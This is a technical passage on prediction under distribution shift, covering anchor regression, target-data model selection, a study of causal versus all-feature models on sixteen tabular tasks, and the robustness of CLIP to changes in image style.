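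Kostin and colleagues note that invariant risk minimization and two related methods would choose the four-feature model here, because colour, like the borders of the digits, is equally reliable in both sources.

### Anchor regression

Predicting from the causes alone is best when every feature could shift by an arbitrarily large amount. Most real shifts are smaller, and *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method for shifts of limited size. The method requires an "anchor", a recorded variable that the other variables don't affect, such as the hospital or experimental batch a record comes from.

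Let r = Y − bᵀX be the error of a linear predictor with coefficients b, and let P_A r be the part of that error that a linear function of the anchor can predict. If the anchor is a batch label, P_A r is the average error in each batch. With all variables measured from their averages, anchor regression chooses b to minimize

E[(r − P_A r)²] + γ · E[(P_A r)²].

At γ = 0 the method ignores differences between batches. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the mean squared error, so the method is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalizes predictors whose average error differs between batches. As γ goes to infinity, the method approaches the instrumental variables estimate, which equals the causal coefficients if, among other conditions, the anchor affects Y only through X.

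For any b, the expression above equals the highest mean squared error over shifts in the directions the anchor moved the variables during training, up to √γ times the strength seen there. Minimizing the expression therefore gives the linear predictor with the lowest worst-case error over those shifts. The proof assumes a linear structural causal model in which the noise doesn't change.

In one of the paper's examples, the anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, H is a hidden common cause, and

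X := A + H + N_X
Y := X + 2H + N_Y

where H and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1. Anchor regression gives b = (4 + γ)/(2 + γ), which falls from 5/3 for ordinary least squares towards 1. If a new batch shifts X by a fixed amount s in place of A, the errors are:

| Method | Coefficient | s = 0 | s = 1.8 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
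| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The causal coefficient beats ordinary least squares only when the shift is more than twice as large as in training, and beats anchor regression with γ = 5 only when the shift is more than 3.46 times as large.

The anchor may also affect Y or the hidden cause directly. The guarantee still holds, but the causal coefficient is then generally not identifiable and may not be desirable for prediction. Suppose the batches differ in H instead of X. When H rises by 1, X rises by 1 and Y by 3, so a predictor with a coefficient of 3 has the same average error in every batch. Anchor regression approaches 3 as γ grows, while the causal coefficient of 1 leaves an error that grows with the shift. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with a shift in a hidden cause, where the causal coefficient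 does worse than ordinary least squares at every shift size they plot.

In the skin-cancer example, anchor regression can provide a compromise between using colour and dropping it. Suppose the analyst trains on two equally large clinics, where colour is shifted by +1 and −1 and nothing else differs. Anchor regression then gives colour a weight of 1/(2γ + 3). With γ = 4, the weight is 1/11 and the target risk is 0.42 + t²/121. This is at most about 0.45 for shifts up to 2, and it stays below 1/2 until t = 3.08. An analyst who expects a shift of no more than 2 should therefore give colour a small weight rather than discard it.

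But if the clinics differ only in genetic predisposition, anchor regression returns the original four-feature model for every γ of at least 1, because that model's average error is the same in both clinics and so the penalty is zero. Even if the next shift is in the same direction as past shifts, the analyst has to judge how large it might be.

### When the anchor is hidden or the target has no labels

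The variable that differs between populations is often something that nobody records exactly, such as smoking habits or socioeconomic status. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, study what happens when the analyst has only a noisy proxy for it. For a single anchor with variance 1, anchor regression with the true anchor protects against shifts whose mean square is at most γ. With a proxy, the limit falls to

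1 + (γ − 1) · ρ,

where ρ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. If γ = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 3 instead of 5. The data don't identify ρ, so the analyst can't tell how much protection she has.

Two proxies W and Z with independent noise solve this problem. When the anchor is one-dimensional, the method replaces E[rW]²/E[W²] in the penalty with E[rW] · E[rZ]/E[WZ]. The noise in W inflates E[W²] but not E[WZ], so the new penalty equals the one the true anchor would give. If the anchor has several dimensions, each proxy must reflect all of them.

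Oberst and colleagues also let the analyst specify the anchor's mean and variance expected in the target. They tested these methods on hourly air pollution in five Chinese cities, training on three seasons and predicting the fourth, with temperature as the proxy. In 11 of 20 tests, cross-validation on the training seasons chose ordinary least squares. In the other nine, the average error was 0.537 for ordinary least squares, 0.531 for anchor regression and 0.525 for the version targeted to the new season's temperatures. The improvements over ordinary least squares were only about 1% and 2%.

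Other methods use unlabelled target data to find out what has shifted. Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, look for combinations of features that predict Y in the source and have similar second moments in source and target. A penalty balances these two aims, much as γ does. They prove that when the penalty is strong, the method nearly always avoids the directions that a hidden, shifting common cause affects.

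But a strong penalty would backfire in the skin-cancer example. The average of Y rises by 2t in the target because its causes rise. A prediction that uses only features whose averages don't change can't capture this rise, so its risk would be at least 4t².

All the sets and risks so far rest on the assumption that the mechanism of Y stays the same. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow it to change, provided that Y has an effect whose mechanism is stable. Suppose Y is now either sick or healthy, and among people with a given sun exposure the texture score averages 2 for the sick and 0 for the healthy. If it averages 0.5 among target patients with that exposure, a quarter of them are sick. This is the label-shift correction for X-rays, applied separately at each level of sun exposure.

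### Adding a few labelled target cases

To choose between models with a few labelled target cases, Kostin and colleagues start with a collection of feature sets that might be invariant. If the analyst knows the causal graph but isn't sure whether texture shifts, the collection contains the causes alone and the causes with texture. They train one linear model per set on the source data, add the model with all features, and split the target cases into two halves. The procedure then has two steps:

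1. Fit a new model on the first half of the target cases alone. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ from this model's by more than its likely estimation error. If no candidate is left, use the new model.
2. Combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, using the second half. Discard those whose predictions are too far from the average, and repeat until nothing changes.

The first step prevents the source data from doing serious harm, because even if all the candidates are bad, the result is about as good as training on the target cases alone. The second step averages the candidates because picking the one with the lowest error on n target cases is less reliable. With M candidates, picking one guarantees a risk within about √(log M/n) of the best candidate's, whereas good averaging methods get within about log M/n. For eight candidates and a hundred cases, these gaps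 are 0.14 and 0.02, ignoring constant factors.

For d features, the upper bound on the excess risk of the whole procedure is roughly the smaller of

- d/n, the rate for training on the target alone, and
- the excess risk of the best candidate, plus the largest gap between candidates that n cases can't reveal, plus an error that vanishes as the source data grow.

If the best candidate is nearly optimal and the next best has a target risk higher by Δ, about log M/Δ target cases are enough to make the middle term zero. Training on the target alone needs about d/ε cases to reach an excess risk of ε, which can be far more. But the theorem also requires at least about d · log d target cases, however large the shift.

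The matching lower bound applies to the case of two candidates and unlimited source data. If n is smaller than some constant divided by Δ, every method has some source and target on which its excess risk is at least Δ/8 with some fixed probability. A method that must pick one of the two candidates can pick the worse one.

The reason for 1/Δ is easiest to see when the better candidate is optimal. The gap Δ is then the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions, so the predictions typically differ by √Δ. Outcomes in the target data have noise of roughly constant size, so it takes about 1/Δ cases to detect a difference of √Δ.

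### A shift of 3, and a shift of 1

Suppose t = 3 and the analyst must choose between the four-feature model and the one without colour. Their target risks are 1.33 and 0.50, so Δ is 0.83 and 1/Δ is only 1.2. By a rough calculation, if she picks the model with the lower average squared error on eight target cases, she will be wrong about 3% of the time.

At t = 1 the four-feature model is slightly better, with a risk of 0.44 against 0.50. The same comparison would take about 320 cases to reduce the chance of a wrong choice to 5%. A smaller gap takes more cases to detect, but a wrong choice then adds less risk, here only 0.06. The 1/Δ guarantee is of little use here because it requires the best candidate's excess risk to be small compared with the gap. The excess risk is 0.11, about twice the gap.

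Target cases also help in the two-source example, because the analyst can keep all eight sets that pass the invariance tests as candidates instead of taking their intersection. At t = 3 their target risks range from 0.5, for the causes with texture, to 11, for X₁ alone, which is the intersection. As t grows, the risks of six sets grow in proportion to t², while the risks of the other two, the causes alone and the causes with texture, stay constant. Large shifts therefore make the six unstable sets easy to reject, but they don't make it easier to choose between the two stable sets, whose risks differ by 1/2 at every t.

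Kostin and colleagues simulated this example with 1,000 source cases and either four or eight target cases. They compared three collections: the causes with texture plus the four-feature model, the eight sets that contain X₁, and all sixteen sets. At small shifts, all three did about as well as the four-feature model. At medium shifts, four target cases were too few to reject the unstable sets, and the largest collections did worst. Using eight cases greatly reduced this problem. At large shifts, the risk approached 1/2 for all three collections, even the one that required no causal knowledge.

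### How much causal knowledge adds

The advantage of the best invariant model over the four-feature model is t²/9 − 1/6, which grows from 0.83 at t = 3 to 3.83 at t = 6. Kostin and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for nearly all linear models without hidden common causes in which constants or independent noise shift the features: the risk of an invariant set stays the same, while the risk of any other set grows in proportion to t². About log M/t² target cases, plus the fixed minimum, are then enough to do as well as the worst invariant set in the collection. Better causal knowledge improves this guarantee by removing the weaker invariant sets.

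These results support using causal knowledge when the shift is large and target labels are scarce, but it becomes less valuable as labels increase. In the skin-cancer example, a model trained from scratch on about 16 target cases has an expected risk of 1/2, the same as the best invariant model. The number of target cases needed grows in proportion to the number of features, d. If the analyst knows that only constants have changed, she can estimate the four-feature model's average error from three target cases and subtract it, which gives an expected risk of 0.44.

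Causal knowledge also doesn't always narrow the choice of features much. Kostin and colleagues describe a linear model in which every feature is a symptom whose mechanism may shift. Any non-empty set of symptoms can be the best choice, since the target may be one where only the other symptoms shift. Even if all but one of the d features are causes and only the remaining symptom can shift, we must keep at least 2^(d−1) + 1 sets to be certain of including the best one. For four features, that is nine of the sixteen possible sets.

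### Tests on a light tunnel and on gene activity

The paper's first test on real data uses the light tunnel from the stable-blanket experiments to predict one light sensor from other variables, nine in all. The sources are three environments with 10,000 measurements each, and the target is a new intervention that shifts the data strongly. The candidates are the feature sets that pass the invariance tests in the sources. On 6,000 new measurements, the model trained on pooled source data had the highest average error over 50 runs, followed by anchor regression, then the intersection from Invariant Causal Prediction. The two-step procedure had a low error with few target cases, and with more target cases it beat simply selecting the best candidate.

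In a second test, the researchers predicted the brightness of the tunnel's light from camera images. They trained 21 candidate models on top of a pretrained image network, using ordinary training, invariant risk minimization and a method that minimizes the worst error over environments on every combination of three source environments. With all three sources, the three methods produced very similar models, all with high target errors. Simple selection sometimes did worse than training on the target cases alone, while the two-step procedure avoided this. The averages come from only five runs.

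The third test uses the ten most active genes in a set of human cells, with one gene as the outcome and the other nine as features. The sources are undisturbed cells and cells from three experiments that each suppressed one gene. The target is the experiment with the largest shift, with 5 to 60 labelled cells for adaptation and 62 for testing. Invariant Causal Prediction rejected every feature set, probably because many unmeasured genes affect the measured ones, so Kostin and colleagues used all 512 possible sets as candidates. This tests how well the procedure chooses among models, but it can't show a benefit from causal knowledge, because including every possible set uses no causal knowledge.

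The paper presents the errors from all three tests only as plots. The procedure needs two constants that determine how readily it discards candidates. The researchers estimated these from the target cases with a rule that worked well in practice but may not meet the conditions of their theorem.

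## Sixteen tabular tasks where causal features did not generalize better

In the skin-cancer example, dropping an unstable symptom improves predictions only after a large shift. Only real data can show how often shifts that large occur in the features a causal analysis would drop. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared models that use only the causes of an outcome with models that use every available feature. On all sixteen tasks, the models with every feature did at least as well, both on the population the training data came from and on a new one.

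### The tasks

Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a collection of tabular datasets that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt published in 2023. Nastl and Hardt added the last two in the table. The features have names, such as age or education, so researchers can look up what is known about their causal role. In each task, a recorded attribute separates the source from the target:

| Outcome | What separates source and target | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
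|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt of food stamps | US region | 28 | 25 | 12 | – |
| Income above $56,000 | US region (target: New England) | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Public health coverage | Disability | 19 | 16 | 8 | – |
| Unemployment | Education (target: no high-school diploma) | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting for president | US region (target: the South) | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Diabetes | Race (target: everyone except white people) | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
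| High blood pressure | Weight (target: overweight or obese) | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Low college completion rate | Type of college | 118 | 34 | 11 | – |
| Correct answer in a learning tool | School | 15 | 13 | 9 | – |
| Long stay in intensive care | Insurance (target: Medicare) | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Death in hospital | Insurance (target: Medicare) | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |
| Readmission to hospital | Admission route (target: emergency room) | 46 | 42 | 5 | – |
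| High blood lead in children | Family income (target: poorer families) | 7 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Sepsis | Time in intensive care (target: over 47 hours) | 40 | 39 | 5 | – |
| Heavy use of health care | Insurance (target: private only) | 218 | 129 | 20 | – |
| Household income at least three times the poverty line | Citizenship (target: non-citizens) | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |

### Which features count as causes

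Nastl and Hardt sorted the features with the help of published research, government information and a medical practitioner. They call a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue for. The arguably causal features include the causal ones, features that the outcome may affect in turn, and features that plausibly, but not certainly, affect the outcome. A feature is anti-causal if the outcome almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue for. Some features, such as the year of a survey, fit none of these descriptions.

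The diabetes task uses about 1.4 million records from a US health survey. Its four causal features are education, sex, marital status and whether the person has ever smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Another thirteen features are arguably causal, including weight, diet, exercise and income. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. The six anti-causal features include high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and health insurance. Health insurance counts as anti-causal because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to buy it. The remaining two features are the state and the year of the survey.

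Many of these decisions are open to debate. Nastl and Hardt classified marital status as causal for diabetes and arguably causal for unemployment, but as neither for income, because they found no research causally linking it to income.

### Training and results

For each task and feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained up to 23 kinds of model, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift, such as invariant risk minimization. On eight tasks they trained only twelve kinds, because there was too little data from separate training environments for methods that compare environments. They ran 50 trials of each kind with different settings and kept the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out source data. They trained 42,000 models for the main results and more than 500,000 in all.

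They then compared the best results for each feature set:

| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All features at least as accurate as either causal selection, in source and target | 16 of 16 |
| Arguably causal features at least as accurate as causal ones, in source and target | 16 of 16 |
| Models with causal features give nearly everyone the more common answer | 7 of 16 |
| Accuracy drops significantly less with all features than with causal ones | 7 of 16 |
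| No detectable difference in the drop between all and arguably causal features | 15 of 16 |

"At least as accurate" allows for statistical error, so some of the sixteen results may be ties. The abstract makes the stronger claim of better accuracy "without exception". The comparison also picks the best kinds of model partly by their accuracy on the target, which nobody could do before deployment. All the feature sets benefit from this, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

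Nastl and Hardt show accuracies only in plots. The axes, which cover all three feature sets and a model that gives everyone the same answer, run over roughly these ranges:

| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 68–84% | 60–80% |
| Diabetes | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | 96.6–97.4% | 95–96% |

The choice of features greatly affects the results for income, where the causal set contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. For diabetes, all the results are within about one percentage point of each other.

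One reason is that accuracy can miss useful information when the outcome is rare. Judging by the plots, about 13% of the white respondents have diabetes. Suppose that high blood pressure occurs in 70% of people with diabetes and 30% of everyone else. High blood pressure then raises the probability of diabetes from 13% to 26%, but the best yes-or-no prediction is still "no". A feature changes the accuracy only if it raises some people's probability of diabetes above 50%.

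Nastl and Hardt therefore repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and reached the same conclusions. A model that always gives the same answer has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and the plot for diabetes ends near 56%, so even the best of these models miss most people with diabetes. Accuracy and balanced accuracy only assess yes-or-no answers, so they can't show whether a model's probabilities remain correct in the target, which is what an invariant feature set should guarantee.

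### Effects of the outcome were useful

In the five tasks with anti-causal features, models that used only these features did no better in the source than a constant answer, and in two tasks they did extremely poorly in the target. But adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved target accuracy in all five. An effect of the outcome helps as long as its mechanism stays much the same, which is also why the nurse's reading was useful in the blood-pressure clinic. Diabetes, for example, probably raises blood pressure in a similar way in people of different races.

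Features with no obvious causal link to the outcome also helped. When Nastl and Hardt removed these features one at a time, target accuracy fell significantly for several of them, including marital status for predicting income and opinions on abortion or gun control for predicting voting. In the sepsis task, one such feature was the hospital. The X-ray models failed because they relied on recognizing the hospital, but the sepsis source and target differ in how long patients have been in intensive care. If the same hospitals appear in both, differences in risk between hospitals can carry over to the target.

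### Methods that search for stable or causal features

Nastl and Hardt tested five methods that look for stability across environments, including invariant risk minimization, on the eight tasks with enough environments. None beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any task, and the methods' accuracy was mostly between that of these models and that of ordinary models trained on the causal features. The results don't show whether the methods found something similar to the causal features or just predicted poorly.

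The researchers chose each method's penalty strength by accuracy on the source data, which may have disadvantaged the methods, as it would on the coloured digits.

Methods for discovering causes from data did no better. Invariant Causal Prediction was practical for six tasks. In four it rejected every set of features, and for voting it found no causes. For unemployment it returned the person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the past week, which is an effect of unemployment.

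The PC algorithm, which infers a causal graph from conditional independences, found causes in only four of fourteen tasks. For diabetes, both PC and a related algorithm that allows for hidden variables returned only high blood pressure, which Nastl and Hardt regard as an effect of diabetes. A newer method, which they ran on only 1,000 records per task, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause of unemployment. They did not pursue that method further. Models trained on the features from the other three algorithms never outperformed models trained on the arguably causal features.

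### The minimax theorem

The case for causal features often rests on a theorem that Nastl and Hardt take from a 2018 paper by Nicolai Meinshausen. A simple version for squared error shows how it works. Suppose that

Y := f(X) + N,

where X contains all the causal parents of Y, f depends only on those parents, and the noise N has mean zero. Now consider every target in which someone sets all the features to fixed values a, without changing the mechanism of Y. In such a target, the risk of a predictor g is

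Var(N) + (f(a) − g(a))².

The causal predictor f has a risk of Var(N) whatever values the features are set to. Any other predictor g has a higher risk for at least some values, so f has the lowest worst-case risk. If f and g are different linear functions, the risk of g has no upper limit. Effects of Y do not help predict it in these targets because they are set along with the other features and no longer depend on Y.

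The theorem limits how badly the causal predictor can do, but it doesn't imply that this predictor is best on any particular target. A predictor that uses all features could therefore do better on any number of targets, including these sixteen, even if every premise held. Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem and question how realistic its premises are. We can check each premise on their datasets.

The 25 features for diabetes do not include all of its causal parents, since age and family history are missing. The conservative selection also leaves out likely causes that the data do contain. For income, it omits education and occupation because a person's income can influence both.

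The assumption that the mechanism of the outcome stays the same may fail in several tasks, because the attribute that separates source and target is probably itself a cause of the outcome. For example, a lack of education makes unemployment more likely, and obesity makes high blood pressure more likely. In a selection diagram, Δ then has an arrow to Y unless the effect passes entirely through other variables in the diagram. If that arrow is present, no set of features passes the graphical test. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists expect causal effects to vary. Smaller classes, for instance, improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

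Invariant Causal Prediction's rejection of every set in four tasks is further evidence against the first two premises. If the features included all the parents and the mechanism of Y were constant, the set of parents should usually have passed. But this evidence is limited, because the method can also reject a stable set when the statistical model it uses is too simple. The income test, for instance, used about 121,000 records, enough to detect differences that hardly affect predictions.

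The targets in these datasets are other groups of people, in whom the features still depend on one another in broadly similar ways. The theorem's worst case lets the features change by any amount, which for diabetes would mean setting people's blood pressure without regard to whether they are ill, and none of the datasets resembles that. Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations in which they shifted the outcome, the features or the hidden common causes by up to ten standard deviations of the noise. Using all features was best except when only the anti-causal features shifted and the shift was strong, in which case the causal features did better.

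### Whether the test was fair

A defender of causal methods can object that the study did not test a complete set of causes. A model that uses only some of the causes is not guaranteed to be stable, as in the treatment example, where nobody had recorded severity. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that their selections only approximate the true parents and that hidden causes may affect both the features and the outcome.

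Part of the paper's answer is the arguably causal set, a wider selection that should contain nearly every parent in the data. This set also did no better than all features. But in some tasks the comparison tests very little because the two sets are nearly the same. The arguably causal set contains more than 80% of the features in seven tasks, and 39 of the 40 in the sepsis task.

The researchers also checked whether misclassified features could explain the results. They removed causal features one at a time and, in tasks where it was feasible, added each omitted feature individually to the arguably causal set. For fourteen tasks, they also tried 500 random subsets of the features. With one exception, no smaller set clearly outperformed the full set in the target domain.

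These checks make it unlikely that one misclassified feature produced the result, but they can't make up for a cause that nobody measured. The random subsets are also limited evidence, because the 23 income features have more than eight million subsets, and a subset that leaves out an unstable feature usually leaves out many useful ones too.

The exception was predicting whether a student answers a question correctly on the first attempt. Every feature subset that beat the full set left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so the result is not evidence that causal features generalize better. Nastl and Hardt don't explain the result, but they note that the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the ten target schools. A model may have learned little about the skills that are common in the target schools.

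The income task has a similar problem. State is one of its features, but the training data include no New England states and so contain no information about the effect of living in one. In the voting task, state is even classified as a causal feature, although the training data include no Southern states.

The objection weakens the study more as a test of the theory than as a guide to practice, because most engineers also have incomplete lists of causes. The first version of the paper, *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (2024), concluded that practitioners "might as well train the best possible model on all available features". The final version limits this advice to the datasets in the study, which is all the evidence supports.

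### Splitting a drop in accuracy into two parts

A drop in accuracy doesn't show which kind of shift caused it. Let r(x) be a model's expected loss in the source for cases with features x, and r*(x) the same in the target. Then

target risk − source risk = (E*[r(X)] − E[r(X)]) + E*[r*(X) − r(X)],

where E* is an average over the target and E an average over the source. The first part arises because the target has a different mix of cases, and the second because P(Y given X) has changed. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky split performance drops along these lines, as do Liu and colleagues in their WhyShift study. To calculate the first part, the source must contain cases like those in the target, since r(x) is otherwise unknown.

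Take an invented disease that affects 10% of younger people and 25% of older ones, and a model that always answers "healthy". If 20% of the source population is older, the model errs 13% of the time. Two different targets would raise its error to 17.5%:

| | Share of older people | Disease among younger people | Disease among older people | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 10% | 25% | 13% |
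| Target with an older population | 50% | 10% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Target with a higher risk at every age | 20% | 14% | 31.5% | 17.5% |

If age is a feature, the whole increase in the first target comes from the mix of cases, and the whole increase in the second comes from P(Y given X). If nobody has recorded age, both increases look like a change in P(Y given X), because the disease has become more common among people with the same recorded features. The split therefore depends on the choice of features, as does whether a shift is called "covariate shift" or "concept shift".

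The diabetes task has this problem because its data don't include age. A model that always answers "no diabetes" loses 4.7 percentage points of accuracy in the target, where the disease is more common. The choice of features made little difference to the drop, which was between about 4 and 5 points for every feature set. Nastl and Hardt also report a measure of each kind of shift for every task, but these measures have no common scale. The concept shift measure ranges from 0.01 for lead in children's blood to about 47 billion for length of stay in intensive care. It can't show how much of a drop in accuracy comes from a change in P(Y given X).

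Causal features have an advantage only when the drop occurs because the mechanism of an effect of Y has changed. If only the mix of cases has changed, a flexible model with enough data gains nothing from dropping features. If the mechanism of Y itself has changed, or an unmeasured cause has become more common, a model that uses only the measured causes is generally wrong too.

### When accuracy rises in both places

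In Nastl and Hardt's results, the feature sets that predicted better in the source also predicted at least as well in the target. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller et al., 2021) had already described a strong correlation between models' source and target accuracy. Where it holds, an engineer can choose the model with the highest source accuracy and expect it to do comparatively well in the target. The pattern is reversed for the coloured digits, where the colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule in training but less accurate in the test.

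Salaudeen and colleagues replied in 2025 that benchmarks with a positive correlation cannot test robustness to spurious features, because a benchmark can show the benefit of ignoring a feature only if using it makes predictions worse in the target. In the X-ray example, using the token helped as long as its relation to the disease stayed about the same. If that relation were similar across a benchmark of sixteen hospitals, models that used the token would score better at all of them, and the scores would not reveal the problem at a seventeenth hospital where the relation is reversed.

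The sixteen tasks are still informative despite this argument, because they provide some evidence of how often reversals happen, although they aren't a random sample of the settings where people use prediction models. Datasets chosen because a feature reverses can show only how a method copes with a reversal. Nastl and Hardt conclude that advocates of causal methods should now supply real datasets on which these methods succeed.

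They suggest starting with two medical cases. In the 1990s, researchers used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients had a low enough risk of death to be treated at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk only because hospitals sent them to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A model that learned this relation would have recommended sending them home. The relation might hold at every hospital with the same policy, so testing the model at other hospitals might not reveal the danger. The relation fails when someone uses the model to change the treatment, and that intervention is much more like those in the theorem than a move from one US region to another is.

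In the other case, researchers trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Performance fell sharply in 2008, when the hospital changed its record system. It held up well when the researchers first combined different measurements of the same bodily quantity into clinical concepts defined by experts. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this supports causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. A simpler explanation may be that the new system stored the same measurements under new labels, so combining the labels gave the model features it had already seen in training.

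## Models trained on web-scale data: does breadth remove the problem?

Methods that look for causal or stable features have rarely beaten ordinary training on real data, including DomainBed's images and the sixteen tabular tasks. Training on broader data has a better record. The best-known example is CLIP, an image model OpenAI released in 2021, which was far more robust than earlier models on several standard tests. Later experiments traced this robustness to the variety of its training images. If variety is enough, engineers should collect data instead of worrying about causal diagrams.

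### CLIP and the case for breadth

Earlier image classifiers mostly learned from ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million images sorted into 1,000 classes. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the web. It has one network for images and one for text, trained to give similar outputs for an image and its caption. To classify a new image, CLIP compares it with short texts such as "a photo of a banana" and picks the closest match. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

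Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, tested CLIP on seven datasets that differ from ImageNet in natural ways. Some contain sketches or artworks, others show objects from odd angles, and one, ImageNetV2, repeats ImageNet's own collection procedure. A standard network trained on ImageNet made five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet itself. CLIP models reduced the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and the shifted datasets by up to 75%. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. They add that years of work on training techniques had produced no improvement on that dataset.

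Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on shifted data too, the "accuracy on the line" pattern from the tabular tasks. Researchers therefore measure effective robustness, which is

(accuracy on the shifted data) − β(accuracy on ImageNet),

where β gives the shifted accuracy that we would expect from an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness: the number of training images, their distribution, the captions, the texts used for classification, and the loss function. Earlier work had already shown that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, which rules out size alone. To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. Training CLIP on these images and texts gave no more robustness than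 training an ordinary classifier on the same images.

They also tried the reverse, training on a broad dataset with almost no use of language. They trained a network on about 15 million Flickr images without the text, then taught it ImageNet's classes using images whose captions contained a class name. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted datasets. A CLIP model trained on the same collection reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust. The classification texts and the loss function also made little difference, which left the distribution of the images as the remaining explanation. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that CLIP models trained on any of six broad datasets are robust, while those trained on captioned ImageNet images are not.

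Two results from this period already suggested limits. When Radford and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to fit a new classifier on top of CLIP's features, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted datasets fell slightly. Radford and colleagues left the explanation open, but the classifier may have learned patterns peculiar to ImageNet, much as the X-ray models learned to recognize hospitals. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was no more robust than ImageNet models to artificial image corruptions.

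### Removing the test images, and then the whole style

CLIP was trained on images from the web, which is full of sketches, so a dataset of sketches may not be a distribution shift for it, as it would be for a model trained only on photographs. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for copies of test images. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and they estimated that overlap raised accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on any dataset. But training images that are similar to the test images, without being copies, can also help a model.

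Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, therefore removed the similar images too. They started with a deduplicated set of about 200 million captioned web images from the public LAION collection and added ImageNet's training images. For each sketch in the test set, they found the most similar ImageNet image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million images and left a dataset no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. They then trained CLIP again from scratch.

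Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet-trained model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would have scored about 14%, so most of the advantage remained. This is probably the best single result in favour of breadth. However, as the paper acknowledges, the procedure might delete a sketch of a dog and keep thousands of sketches of other animals.

A year later, some of the same researchers closed this gap by removing all renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, from the training data (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the images in one of the 2023 training sets, around 11 million, were renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images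 and compared it with models trained on the same number of images of other kinds. They also removed wrongly classified images from the test sets.

| Training images (57 million each) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

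The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, which could have confused the comparison. They can't explain the gap in the last row, where the data contain only the two clear types. The model trained without renditions did as well on natural images but less than half as well on renditions. The ratio was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

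Breadth still helped a little across styles. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with hundreds of classes, and models trained on a larger set of natural images needed fewer renditions in training to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, varied the mix of styles more finely. They trained CLIP models on mostly natural images plus various combinations of clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. All the models then had to classify sketches from the same group of classes, which I will call the test classes in the table only for brevity:

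| Training data | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes |
|---|---|
| Natural images only | 19.5% |
| Natural images and the four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| All styles, including sketches of the test classes | 44.3% |

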